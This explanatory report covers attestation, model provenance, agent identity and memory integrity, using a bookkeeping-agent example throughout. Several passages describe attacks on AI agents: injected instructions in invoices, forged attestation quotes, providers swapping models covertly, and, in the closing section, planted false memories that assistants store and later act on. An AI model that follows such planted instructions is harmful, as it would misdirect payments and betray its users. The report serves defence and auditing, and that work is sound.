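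The log doesn't depend on TLS, because the quote covers the logger's public key. If the firm relays a quote from the rented server, it must also present that server's log, and the bank's statement would show any payments made from the office computer.

### Takeovers that leave the measurement unchanged

An attestation quote can have the right measurement even when an attacker controls the software. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the operating system runs with access to all its memory. If nothing measures the tables, a malicious host can insert code without changing the expected measurement. Researchers demonstrated this with the BadAML attack. The Ritual engineer warned in 2026 that Google Cloud published no signed reference values for its tables.

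Google publishes and signs the measurements of its firmware, so a customer can confirm that a machine loaded the version Google intended. But Google had not published the source code, so outsiders had to work out what the firmware does from the compiled program.

An attacker can also take over a system after it has been measured. StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, lets a malicious host run its own code inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), the attack can recover a private RSA key from a single faulty signature. On an unpatched server, it might therefore expose the key that a protected logger uses to sign its checkpoints. AMD released the main fixes in July and October 2025.

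### Which old quotes keep their value

When a manufacturer learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the key's certificate. After TEE.fail, the researchers ran a bot that issued fake quotes signed with a genuine key. Intel updated its revocation lists in November 2025 and told verifiers to fetch the new ones. It warned that the sample checking tool supplied with the bot contained an old list and would keep accepting the fakes. Revocation also depends on somebody noticing the theft, which may never happen if the thief forges only a few quotes.

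Suppose the bookkeeping firm has used a new server since March, and in July the auditor learns that someone has forged quotes with that server's key. Nobody knows when the key leaked. January's quote came from the old server, which had its own key, so this leak doesn't affect it. The later quotes are in doubt because a thief can use the key in July to answer a nonce from March, so nothing inside a quote shows that it is older than the leak.

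A witnessed registration time can show that a quote was made before the signing key leaked. If the auditor logs the hash of each quote as soon as it arrives, and witnesses countersign the log's checkpoint with the date, then every quote the checkpoint covers must have existed by that date. If that date is earlier than the leak, the thief cannot have made those quotes.

The auditor then needs the earliest date the key could have leaked. Suppose that only a physical attack could have taken the key, and that a technician found the seals on the server's case intact on 10 May.

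| Quote | Registration | Value after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Witnessed on 31 March | Kept, because it existed before 10 May |
| 30 April | None; the firm first produced it in June | Lost, because a thief could have made it in June |
| 31 May | Witnessed on 31 May | Uncertain, because the key may already have leaked |
| 30 June | Witnessed on 30 June | Uncertain, for the same reason |

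The April quote may be genuine, but the auditor can no longer tell.

Without the seals, registration would not make any of the four reliable. The firm could have taken the key in March and registered a forged quote on time every month, since witnesses check that the log is consistent, not that its entries are true. The date an attack was published doesn't rule out earlier forgery, because someone may have found the method before then. Seals also provide no evidence about software attacks. If those are possible, forgery could have begun as early as the day the firm gained control of the host. A quote relayed from another machine is misleading no matter how promptly the auditor registers it.

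Replacing keys regularly limits the damage from a stolen key only if the thief cannot use it to work out earlier keys. Forward-secure logging prevents this. According to Shen and Qin, AMD instead designed its scheme so that anyone with the secret for newer firmware can compute the secrets for older firmware, which allows machines to return to an earlier version. If the secret for a server's June firmware leaks, a thief can also forge quotes for the firmware it ran in March.

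Revocation also affects old evidence, because a verifier with the current list will reject the genuine March quote along with the forgeries. The auditor should therefore register the quote together with the result of the March check and the revocation list used for it. If the quote provably existed in March, that list is the right one to check it against, even though it would let forgeries through today.

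The firm could run one logger on Intel hardware and another on AMD hardware to help protect against a flaw in one company's design. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) argues that a compromise of Intel's supply chain would not invalidate proofs from AMD hardware, and vice versa. Using both would help less against someone with physical access to both machines, since TEE.fail affected both manufacturers.

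Checkpoints of the attested log that witnesses countersigned before 10 May still show that the measured logger wrote the entries they cover. For later entries, the countersignatures still fix the order and expose changes made afterward, but the auditor no longer knows which program wrote the entries and has to compare the payments with the bank's statement.

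## Proving which model is running and how it was trained

In April the bookkeeping firm replaced the old model's weights file with another. The simplest way to identify a weights file is to hash it and sign the hash.

A different hash shows that the model has changed, but not by how much. Suppose a model has only three weights, 0.7312, −0.2189 and 0.4051. To save memory, the firm quantises the model, storing the weights less precisely as 0.7, −0.2 and 0.4. The quantised model may give almost the same answers, but its hash is completely different. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, also changes the hash completely, even if it alters only one weight in the ninth decimal place. An unrelated model would have a different hash too, so the auditor could not tell it from a rounded copy by the hash alone.

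An unchanged hash can also be misleading. The firm could delete "never pay an invoice without a matching order" from the system prompt, or give the agent a new payment tool, and the hash of the weights would still match January's.

### Signing a model's files

A published model normally consists of several files: the weights, a configuration, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model processes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the OMS format, which lists the hash of every file and puts one signature over the whole list. A user hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the list and checks the signature.

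The publisher can sign the model with a long-lived key or use Sigstore. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that Sigstore confirms the publisher's identity, issues a short-lived certificate and records the signature in a public log. The log shows who signed the model but not which website distributed it.

Nvidia has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. But automatic signature checking is less common, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing the check is still manual when servers download a model to run it. Publishers also often sign only some of the files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through unsigned templates, the files that arrange text before it reaches the model. Signing the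 whole bundle of files and verifying it when the model runs would have prevented the attack.

Signatures can also record which models a model was derived from. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)'s *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) asks producers to create a new signature for every fine-tuned or quantised version and recommends linking it to the signatures of the models that version came from. But if the bookkeeping firm signed a statement that April's model is January's model with extra training on corrected invoices, the auditor could not tell from the signature whether the statement was true. CoSAI's answer is that users can stop trusting a signer found to have lied.

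### How PAL*M measures each step

Attestation can replace the firm's claims with a measurement. *Laminator* (2024) trained models inside an Intel SGX enclave and had the hardware sign hashes of the training inputs and outputs. It handled only classifiers small enough to run on the processor. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to large language models, using a confidential virtual machine and a confidential Nvidia GPU.

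| Operation | Inputs that PAL*M hashes | Outputs that PAL*M hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Model design, training data, settings, tokenizer | Trained model |
| Fine-tuning | Starting model, training data, settings, tokenizer, any adapter | New model |
| Quantisation | Starting model, settings, tokenizer | Quantised model |
| Testing | Model, tokenizer, test data | Score |
| Chat session | Model, tokenizer, latest question | Latest answer, full history of the session |

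The quote contains hashes of the data and the weights, the name of the operation and the measurement of the virtual machine. The data and the weights can stay secret because the auditor needs only their hashes.

PAL*M's list has no separate entry for a prompt template. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a signed record that includes one, along with the scoring rules and hashes of each grant application before and after a program strips out hidden text. A similar record for the bookkeeping agent would reveal the deleted payment rule.

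### Hashing data that arrives in random order

Training data is harder to measure than a model. A large dataset stays on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could replace records after the software has hashed them. PAL*M therefore hashes each record as the training program reads it. But training programs usually read records in random order, and a hash chain would give a different result for each order.

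A multiset hash multiplies the records' hashes together, so the order of the records doesn't change the result. For example, if three invoices have the hashes 5, 8 and 11, their product is 440, and the program divides that by 97 and keeps the remainder, 52.

- Read in the order 5, 8, 11, they give 5 × 8 × 11 = 440, remainder 52.
- Read in the order 11, 5, 8, they also give 440, remainder 52.
- If the disk supplies the second invoice twice and never the third, the result is 5 × 8 × 8 = 320, remainder 29.

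(The toy version is easy to cheat, because invoices with the hashes 5, 4 and 22 would also give 52. PAL*M uses a prime of 2,048 bits in place of 97.)

Someone who controls the disk could still swap invoices 2 and 3 when the program reads them. The product would stay the same, but the order of the training data can affect the resulting model. PAL*M prevents this by hashing each record together with its position in the dataset, so a record in the wrong place gets a different hash. The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once. An auditor who already has an ordinary hash of the dataset can request a separate attestation that both hashes come from the same data.

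### From training data to the deployed model

Each PAL*M quote covers one step. The steps form a lineage because the hash that comes out of one step goes into the next. If the firm had used PAL*M for its April update, the auditor might have received these records:

| Step | Input hashes | Output hash |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the corrected invoices | Original invoices: 14 | Training data: 52 |
| Fine-tune | January's model: 31; training data: 52 | New model: 77 |
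| Quantise | New model: 77 | Smaller model: 20 |
| Answer a request | Smaller model: 20; an invoice | A payment order |

Suppose the firm had secretly trained the new model on more data before quantising it. The extra training would have changed the hash from 77 to, say, 63. The quantisation record would then start from 63, but no earlier record would end at 63.

Like a log, the lineage does not vouch for its contents, so it would not expose a fake supplier's invoices in the original set.

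Chantasantitam and colleagues timed PAL*M on an Intel server with one H100 GPU. These are some of their results, with the datasets left on disk:

| Task | Without PAL*M | With PAL*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tune Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Quantise the same model | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
| Run a standard knowledge test | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
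| Answer 50 prompts in sessions | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Answer single prompts | 15 s | 43 s | 198% |
| Compute statistics on a dataset | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |

The paper's abstract reports under 11% overhead for common operations, but its tables list figures up to 11.4%. The tables calculate overhead by dividing the extra time by the new total time rather than the original time. The baseline already ran in a confidential virtual machine, so none of these figures include the overhead of confidential computing itself.

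Much of the overhead is fixed. Hashing the Llama model took nearly half a minute, which is a long delay for one short answer but matters little if an agent keeps the same model loaded all day. When the training data fitted in protected memory, PAL*M could hash it once, and the overhead for GPT-2 fell to about 0.01%.

Chantasantitam and colleagues used the Tamarin prover to check that a dishonest machine owner could not forge the records without detection. The proof assumes that the Intel and Nvidia hardware works as intended, and the threat model excludes physical attacks and side-channel leaks. A firm with the Intel key stolen in the TEE.fail attack could therefore invent an entire lineage. The prototype used a single GPU. The largest models need training across many machines, and the researchers leave attesting such training to future work.

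### Proving training without special hardware

Earlier researchers repeated parts of a model's training to try to prove how it was trained. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data used in between. An auditor then repeats the training for some of those intervals and checks whether each result is close to the next saved copy.

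The results are seldom identical because GPUs may add numbers in different orders, and rounding can make the total depend on the order. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The auditor has to tolerate such differences, and a cheat can exploit that tolerance. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues showed how to adjust the data so that training appeared to lead from one invented copy of the model to the next. In 2023, Fang and colleagues found forgeries that were more reliable and took less computation. They concluded that the method couldn't be made provably secure without a better understanding of how training works.

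Proof-of-training-data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023, adds further checks. The trainer commits in advance to the random numbers that training will use. The auditor tests whether each saved copy of the model does unusually well on the data it has supposedly just seen, because models briefly overfit to recent examples. These checks caught all the forgeries known at the time. But the auditor still needs the data and the saved copies, which many companies refuse to hand over.

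A zero-knowledge proof avoids that disclosure by convincing the auditor that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In principle, a firm could prove that it ran a stated training procedure on certain data and got a certain model, but the proof must cover the arithmetic of every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems, including Kaizen (2024), which needed 882 seconds to prove a single step for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

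Fine-tuning is easier to prove if only a small adapter changes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds of proving per step for the smaller of two adapter sizes and 31 seconds for the larger. Proving ten thousand steps with the smaller adapter would take roughly two days. The final proof was about 4 megabytes and took less than a fifth of a second to check on a laptop. A firm could do this for an occasional update, but proving the original training of a large language model is still impractical.

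Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the trainer prove the model's loss instead, a measure of how badly it predicts a set of test texts. The trainer first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the trainer cannot tailor the model to them. The trainer then runs the model on the texts and proves the resulting loss.

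The paper reports that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor's check takes less than half a second. These totals add up separate measurements of the main operations on made-up numbers, so they are estimates of how long a full proof would take. Although the paper's title includes "proof of training", the proof shows how a model performs, not how it was trained, so two models with quite different training histories could pass with the same loss.

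Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a committed model produced a particular answer. That would let a customer confirm which model a provider used, but the provider would need a new proof for every answer. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, found that one such system, zkLLM, was about a hundred times slower than their own, VeriAttn. VeriAttn runs the model on an ordinary GPU and has protected software on the processor check the GPU's arithmetic. It is faster because checking a large multiplication takes much less work than repeating it, but the customer must again trust the processor's hardware.

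### Testing a provider from outside

If the firm rents its model, the provider may offer neither attestation nor proofs. The firm can then judge the model only by its answers.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested three of them in depth. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to selected prompts with those of known models. Another three differed substantially from the official version. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

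Poor results alone do not prove that a service has swapped its model, because an unreliable service could also produce them. Zhang and colleagues treat even a fingerprint that matches another model as only supporting evidence. They also note that a service may change its model after passing a test.

A provider can make detection harder by swapping the model for only some requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this. The auditor sends about 200 ordinary prompts, then runs a genuine copy of the claimed model over the answers to see how surprising it finds each one. The score for an answer is

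z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

where surprise is high if the genuine model considered the chosen words unlikely. If the expected surprise is 40, the standard deviation is 5 and the actual surprise is 58, then z is 3.6. The test counts the answers that score above 3.

An honest provider's answers may also score high if it uses a different temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. API-TAIL first finds the temperature that brings the average score as close to zero as possible. This removes a shift that affects all the answers, while unusual answers from another model still stand out. The researchers set the alarm threshold by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. A provider failed if the number of its 200 answers scoring above 3 exceeded this threshold, which ranged from 5 to 8 depending on the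 model and the type of request.

In audits of 26 ordinary honest services, the test raised a false alarm at most 7% of the time. To measure detection, the researchers mixed real answers from substitute models into answers from the genuine one. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing.

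API-TAIL did worst at detecting an older version of the same model. In one setting with long answers, it detected the older version in at most 7% of audits, even when that version had supplied a quarter of the answers. This matters for the bookkeeping agent because, to save money, a provider could keep serving the model that the firm thought it had replaced. In 79% to 99% of audits, the test also flagged an honest service that adds its own system prompt, so an alarm does not always mean a different model.

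Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, warn that a provider may also try to recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine model, while sending everything else to a cheaper one. Their test therefore uses prompts that look like normal traffic. It checks where the provider's answer ranks among answers from a local copy of the genuine model. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. Mei and colleagues, who developed a competing test, compared it with an adapted version of this one. The adapted version caught none of the 10% swaps once they had set its threshold to tolerate all the legitimate configurations. Other researchers have shown that a provider can fake a model's fingerprint.

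Both API-TAIL and the rank test need the genuine model's weights. A firm that rents a closed model has to compare the model's answers with those from the official service instead, which doesn't help if the firm doubts the official service itself.

### What the lineage of April's model leaves open

If the firm fine-tuned the new model itself, an attested lineage can prove that the new model descends from January's. If the firm rented both models, only the provider could supply such a lineage, and the new model may not descend from the old one, because a provider can train a new version from scratch and sell it under almost the same name.

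The two models may behave differently even if one descends from the other. Liang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which further training on specialist text reduced a model's loss on biomedical writing from 1.32 to 0.99, but raised its loss on text like its original training data from 1.19 to 1.63. Similarly, the bookkeeping model might get better at the invoices in its new training data and worse at the awkward ones the auditor tried in January.

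To find out, the auditor has to run January's tests again. PAL*M can tie the new score to the hash of the deployed model, so the firm cannot test one model and deploy another. The old and new models could still behave differently even if their scores are equal. Each might handle 196 of 200 test invoices correctly but fail on different ones, so the auditor should compare their answers invoice by invoice.

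## Keys, names and memory that last across sessions

If the firm switched to an unrelated model in April, the agent that the auditor reviewed in January and the one that pays invoices in June may have little in common except a signing key. The firm can easily keep the same key when it changes the machine or the model, or when the agent's memory is reduced to a summary. The bank checks every payment order against one stored public key, so it doesn't need to know about those changes. Engineers therefore often treat whatever signs with that key as the same agent.

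### What a signature proves about the signer

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed the data. People who read a signed log tend to infer that the agent itself decided to sign it and is the same agent they dealt with before.

A signing key does not reliably identify an agent. Suppose a firm's agent signs payment orders with a key stored in a file. A finance clerk who can read the file can also sign an order, and the bank cannot tell it from one of the agent's. If a disk failure destroys the key and the firm restores the same model, prompt and memory with a new one, the agent will work exactly as before, but the bank will reject its orders.

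### A name, a key and whoever holds it

The IETF draft *The Agent Record* (August 2026) builds an agent's identity from keys and a log. A service called a registry keeps a log for each agent, with checkpoints and witnesses. To claim a name, the agent signs a line of text containing a fixed label, the name and its own public key. The signature shows that whoever claimed the name holds the matching private key, so nobody can register another agent's public key as their own. The fixed label stops anyone from passing off the signature as some other kind of statement.

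The registry must also record who holds the key. The draft's categories include keys held by the agent itself, by a platform or in a hardware security module (a device that signs without releasing the key), and keys split so that any *k* of *n* holders can sign together. A program that checks a signature must show this information next to the result. If the registry lists the bookkeeping agent's key as held by a platform, the auditor knows that the platform's staff may be able to sign too.

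The draft does not require evidence for the disclosure. The firm could say that the agent holds the key while keeping it in a file that the clerk can open. An attestation quote would be better evidence than the firm's statement if it showed that measured software had created the key and never released it.

Other parties can add signed claims about an agent to the registry. The auditor could register the January review this way, which would establish its date and attach it to the agent's name. The auditor could later dispute or retract the review without erasing the original. An earlier version of the format had a serious flaw, because the signature on a dispute did not cover which claim was being disputed.

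### Theft, loss and recovery

Suppose a thief copies the agent's key on 3 June and the firm revokes it on 10 June. The registry logs the revocation, and witnesses fix its position in the log. Entries signed after the revocation are invalid, and entries signed before 3 June are unaffected by the theft. Entries signed between the theft and the revocation could be the agent's or the thief's. The draft's maintainers accept that this period of uncertainty can be shortened but not eliminated.

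They also say it will always be possible to tell whether a signature came before or after a revocation, but this is true only of signatures in the log. A payment order sent straight to the bank is not in the log, so a thief can backdate it to 20 May. If the firm logs the hash of every order before sending it, the bank can refuse any order whose hash was not logged before the revocation.

A key should sign its own revocation. If the key has been lost, the registry can accept a request made through the firm's ordinary login, but it must label that revocation as weaker.

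Losing a key is harder to repair than having it stolen. After a disk failure, the firm and an impostor can both ask the registry to attach a new key to the agent's name, and neither can sign with the old one. The draft therefore allows recovery only through an arrangement recorded in the agent's log before the loss. This can be a rotation key kept offline, a group of key holders, or a signed commitment to a successor. Without such an arrangement, the registry must not attach a new key to the name. If its administrators restore the account anyway, they must record that they did so and must not present the restoration as cryptographic continuity.

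This rule keeps impostors out, but it gives whoever holds the recovery key a lot of power. If the finance director keeps that key in a safe, for example, the director can move the agent's name and whole record to a different program.

### Four verdicts, and a verifier that could be fooled

An agent's record can be exported as a file called a dossier, which the auditor can check offline. The checking program must return one of four verdicts.

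| Verdict | What the program found | How the bookkeeping agent could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Witnessed | Every proof is valid, and a witness whose key the auditor already had countersigned the checkpoint after comparing it with an earlier one | The auditor has had the witness's key since January |
| Consistent-unwitnessed | Every proof is valid under a registry key that the auditor obtained separately, but no such witness signed | The auditor has to trust the registry about dates |
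| Unanchored | Every proof is valid, but all the keys came with the dossier | The firm emailed the dossier and the keys together |
| Diverged | A proof fails, a key differs from the auditor's copy, or a witness refused the checkpoint or saw a conflicting one | The registry rewrote March's entries |

A witness's first signature on a log does not count towards the top verdict, because the witness has no earlier version to compare it with and would also sign a rewritten log. A dishonest registry could get such a signature by renaming a log.

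The maintainers disclose that their own verifier broke these rules. Within one day, two outside reviewers each found a different case in which it checked a signature with a key taken from the record it was testing, so a forged record could have passed. The maintainers then found the same mistake in how the verifier checked the registry's signature on the whole dossier, and this affected the default command in their instructions.

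They also found that the program accepted forged inclusion and consistency proofs for logs with more than 2³² entries. The program works through the levels of a hash tree by repeatedly halving the number of entries. In JavaScript and some other languages, a common shortcut for halving keeps only the last 32 binary digits of a number, so it treats 2³² + 1 as 1. The program then stops before it has connected the old root to the new tree, and the final comparison still succeeds. A forger can claim a log of this size without building one, which would take 136 years at one entry a second.

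The draft now requires ordinary integer division and strict limits on the numbers a verifier accepts. The maintainers run a registry with more than 600 agents, but as of August nobody else had written a verifier from the draft's text. Their own test for version 0.1 requires two independent programmers to write one that way and get identical verdicts on a fixed set of records. The design is meant to let the auditor check records without trusting the registry, so the auditor depends almost entirely on the checking program. Since two reviewers found two serious flaws in a day, the auditor should want a second program before relying on a "witnessed" verdict.

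### KERI's commitment to the next key

An agent that replaces its key needs to show that the new key is its own. For witnesses' keys, the draft recommends signing the change with both the old key and the new one. This does not stop someone who has stolen the old key, because the thief can create a new key and sign with both.

*Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)*, a specification from the digital identity industry group Trust Over IP, solves this with *pre-rotation*. The agent's controller creates the next key in advance and publishes only its hash.

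| Event | Key revealed and used | Hash published for next time |
|---|---|---|
| January: the log starts | A | Hash of B |
| April: first rotation | B | Hash of C |
| June: second rotation | C | Hash of D |

A thief who steals A in February can sign ordinary entries in the agent's name but cannot take over its identity. A valid rotation must reveal B, the key whose hash the firm published in January, and the thief does not have it. The firm shuts the thief out by rotating to B, which it can keep offline until then because B is not needed earlier.

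If the thief gets B before the firm uses it, the damage may be permanent. The thief can rotate first, commit to a next key of their own and appoint new witnesses. KERI's independent observers, called watchers, accept the first version of an event that they see and reject any later one, so the firm's rotation would look like the forgery. To reduce this risk, a controller can require several next keys, stored in different places. The firm can also have its own KERI identity approve each of the agent's rotations, so the thief would have to compromise both identities.

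In KERI, the agent's identifier is normally a hash of its first log entry, which includes the first public key and the commitment to the second. This means no registry is needed to link the name to the key. Anyone can detect two conflicting logs for one identifier and should then stop trusting that identifier, but they may not be able to tell whether a thief or the controller caused the conflict.

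KERI proves continuity of control. If the firm holds A, B and C, it can put a different program behind the identifier in April without breaking any of these rules.

### Identity issued by the operator's infrastructure

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the operator has control. Engineers at companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta wrote the draft. It treats an agent as a workload (a program that runs on a company's servers) and describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). An IETF working group adopted the draft, and a successor replaced it in September 2026.

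Under AIMS, the operator's identity system gives each agent exactly one identifier, which looks like a web address. Before issuing a credential, the system checks the agent and the environment it runs in. The draft lets each operator choose the evidence for this check, which may be an attestation quote, the origin of the software, or only the operator's own assertions. The credential ties the identifier to a key. It soon expires and the system issues another, so someone who stole a one-hour credential could use it for at most an hour.

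AIMS bars the language model from accessing credentials. Otherwise, hidden instructions in an invoice might get the model to reveal them. Keeping credentials in the harness prevents this leak, but a manipulated model can still send the harness a request to sign a payment to the wrong account.

| | Agent Record | KERI | AIMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the name comes from | The key holder claims it at a registry | A hash of the first log entry | The operator's identity system |
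| After theft of the key in use | Revoke the key; signatures from the gap stay in doubt | Rotate to the key chosen in advance | Wait for the credential to expire, or block it |
| After loss of every key | Recover only through an arrangement already in the log | The identifier can no longer be used | The operator issues a new credential |

AIMS suits the bank, which wants to know that an order comes from a program the firm currently authorises. It helps an auditor who doubts the firm much less, because the firm runs the system that issues the identifiers and could give January's identifier to a different agent in June. Kasselman and colleagues also require tamper-evident records of each authorisation, including the checks that influenced it. Those records would help the auditor if someone outside the firm held their checkpoints.

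### An account whose operators did not know the password

In 2024, people from the AI company Nous Research and the Teleport and Flashbots teams tried to move an agent's credentials out of their own reach. Their agent posted on X, formerly Twitter, as tee_hee_he. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* explains how they handed the account over to a program inside an Intel TDX virtual machine:

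1. The developers gave the program the password to an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and replaced the password with one that it generated itself.
2. It logged in to the X account, set another new password and linked the account to that email address. It then removed phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions.
3. The hardware produced a quote that included the account's name.
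4. The program obtained a token that let it post automatically, which it did every 30 minutes.

The published code requests the quote only after changing the password. Anyone who compiles the code and gets the same measurement can conclude that the developers no longer knew the password when the hardware signed the quote. The program also generated a cryptocurrency wallet's private key inside the protected machine. This was simpler because there was no older password to replace.

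The operators kept considerable power, since they had written the program and could switch off the machine. After seven days the program printed the account's credentials for the administrator, so later posts might not have come from the agent. The language model ran elsewhere, and the program reached it through a service called OpenRouter, which the developers acknowledged they had to trust. X could still suspend the account.

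Nous Research presents the result as a truly autonomous agent and calls an agent without such proof a "sophisticated puppet". The experiment supports only the narrower claim that for a week the operators could not log in to the account and post in the agent's name. Even that claim depends on the security of the hardware, and in 2025 researchers forged attestation quotes for Intel TDX.

The bookkeeping firm could use the same method for its payment key. A measured harness would create the key, and the bank would register the public half after checking the quote. The clerk could no longer sign orders by hand. But the firm would still choose which invoices reach the agent, and as the account's owner it could tell the bank to accept a different key.

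Moving and updating the agent would become harder. A key that exists only in protected memory disappears at the next restart. Sealed storage avoids this by encrypting the key so that only particular software on particular hardware can recover it. But the key sealed in February could not be recovered on the new machine in March, and a new version of the harness might not be able to recover it either. The old harness would have to pass the key to its successor under a rule fixed in advance. If the rule allows any successor that the firm's staff approve, they can approve a harness that gives the key back to the firm.

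### Checking memory at the start of a session

A signing key does not protect the notes the agent reads when it starts work. Someone who can edit those notes can change what the agent does next, and the agent will sign any resulting payments with its usual key.

A memory commitment lets the harness detect such an edit. At the end of a session the harness hashes the notes and logs the result. When the next session starts, it hashes them again and compares the two values before the model reads anything.

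In *I Built a Hash Chain for My Own Memory*, teebot (2026), an AI agent that keeps its memory in text files, describes a simple version. A 150-line script records each file's name, its hash and the time in a hash chain. In a demonstration, someone adds the words "injected memory" to a file, and the script reports that the log is intact but the file no longer matches its last entry.

The post lists the script's weaknesses. The script does not sign entries, so it cannot show who changed a file, and somebody has to run it by hand. The log is on the same machine as the notes, so an intruder could rewrite both.

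The Agent Record fixes the last weakness by logging the hash at the registry, which never receives the notes themselves. The draft calls such an entry a seal, though it encrypts nothing and is unrelated to sealed storage. A seal signed with the agent's key shows that a holder of that key committed to the notes, while an unsigned seal shows only that someone with the agent's registry login did.

The draft treats a mismatch as evidence of tampering, but it can also have innocent causes. For example, if the machine crashes after the agent saves a note but before the harness logs the new hash, the next check will fail. The harness should then stop payments and show a person the difference, rather than log the new hash and carry on.

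A match reported by the harness is only as trustworthy as the harness, because the firm could give the model altered notes and have the harness report that they match. An auditor can instead receive the notes and hash them independently, but this checks only the auditor's copy. The auditor still needs attestation, or some other evidence, to know that the model read the same copy.

### Recording a summary or a deletion

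A useful memory changes constantly, so most changes are legitimate. When the firm replaced the agent's notes with a summary in May, the memory's hash changed just as it would have after an attack. The log needs to link the old hash to the new one and include the reason for the change.

Suppose the old notes hash to 58 and the summary hashes to 23. The log might contain:

| Date | Entry | Hash before | Hash after | Other details |
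|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | End of session | 55 | 58 | Three notes added |
| 12 May | Summary | 58 | 23 | Model and instructions used; who approved it; where the old notes are |
| 13 May | Start of session | 23 | 23 | Match |

The Agent Record's seal holds only a hash, an optional name for the store and an optional signature, so the firm would have to log the explanation as a separate event.

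The entries prove that the firm replaced its old notes with a summary on 12 May, but not that the summary was good. The auditor has to compare it with the old notes to find out whether it dropped the warning about the supplier that sends every invoice twice. The firm should therefore keep the old notes, encrypted if necessary, until somebody has compared the two.

Deletions are easier to check if each note has its own hash. Suppose the agent has 200 notes and a supplier asks the firm to erase one that contains personal details. With a single hash for the whole file, the auditor can see only that the file changed, but if the firm keeps 200 hashes in a Merkle tree, it can show that 199 notes are unchanged and one is gone. The log should record when the firm deleted the note, who approved the deletion and why, without repeating the personal details. As with erasable log entries, the hash of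 a short note should also cover a random number.

### Omega's encrypted memory log

Omega, the research system that attests an agent's parts, builds memory protection into the platform. When an agent saves something for later, the platform adds an encrypted entry to an append-only log called AgentStore. Each application has one log, which its agents share. The encryption also detects changes, so a cloud company can't insert a false entry undetected by altering the disk. A trusted counter numbers the entries so that Omega can detect when current data has been replaced with an older copy. An agent's working memory during a task never leaves the protected virtual machine.

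Bodea and colleagues bypass the operating system's usual storage software because it is slow in confidential virtual machines. They measured 273,000 random reads a second in a confidential virtual machine, 380,000 in an ordinary one and 629,000 without a virtual machine.

A hash at a registry lets someone detect an altered note, while AgentStore also prevents the cloud company from reading the notes and does not return altered ones to the agent. Neither can recover a note that the company has deleted from the disk, and Omega explicitly does not defend against denial of service. Omega also does not evaluate the content an agent saves. If an approved agent reads a fraudulent email and stores its contents as a fact, Omega will encrypt, number and return that entry like any other.

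### Planted memories that pass every check

Attackers can therefore get false notes into a protected memory without touching the storage. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden in Memory* with 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory to plant. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code. The attacker controlled only some text in a document that a user gave to an assistant, and used it to try to make the assistant save the false memory, such as that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The attacker could not see or edit the memory and took no part in later conversations.

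OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, with 15 successful attacks on the set of 200 goals that targeted an agent's actions. When a later session retrieved a false memory, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model.

An attack has to get through every stage to do harm. Pulipaka and colleagues estimated how often attacks do this against assistants that use a separate program to manage their memory. Attacks on conversation succeeded 41% to 74% of the time, and attacks on agents succeeded up to 66% of the time when the later task was close to the planted memory's subject. Some defences reduced the number of false memories saved, but they did not work reliably across models or against attackers who adapted to them.

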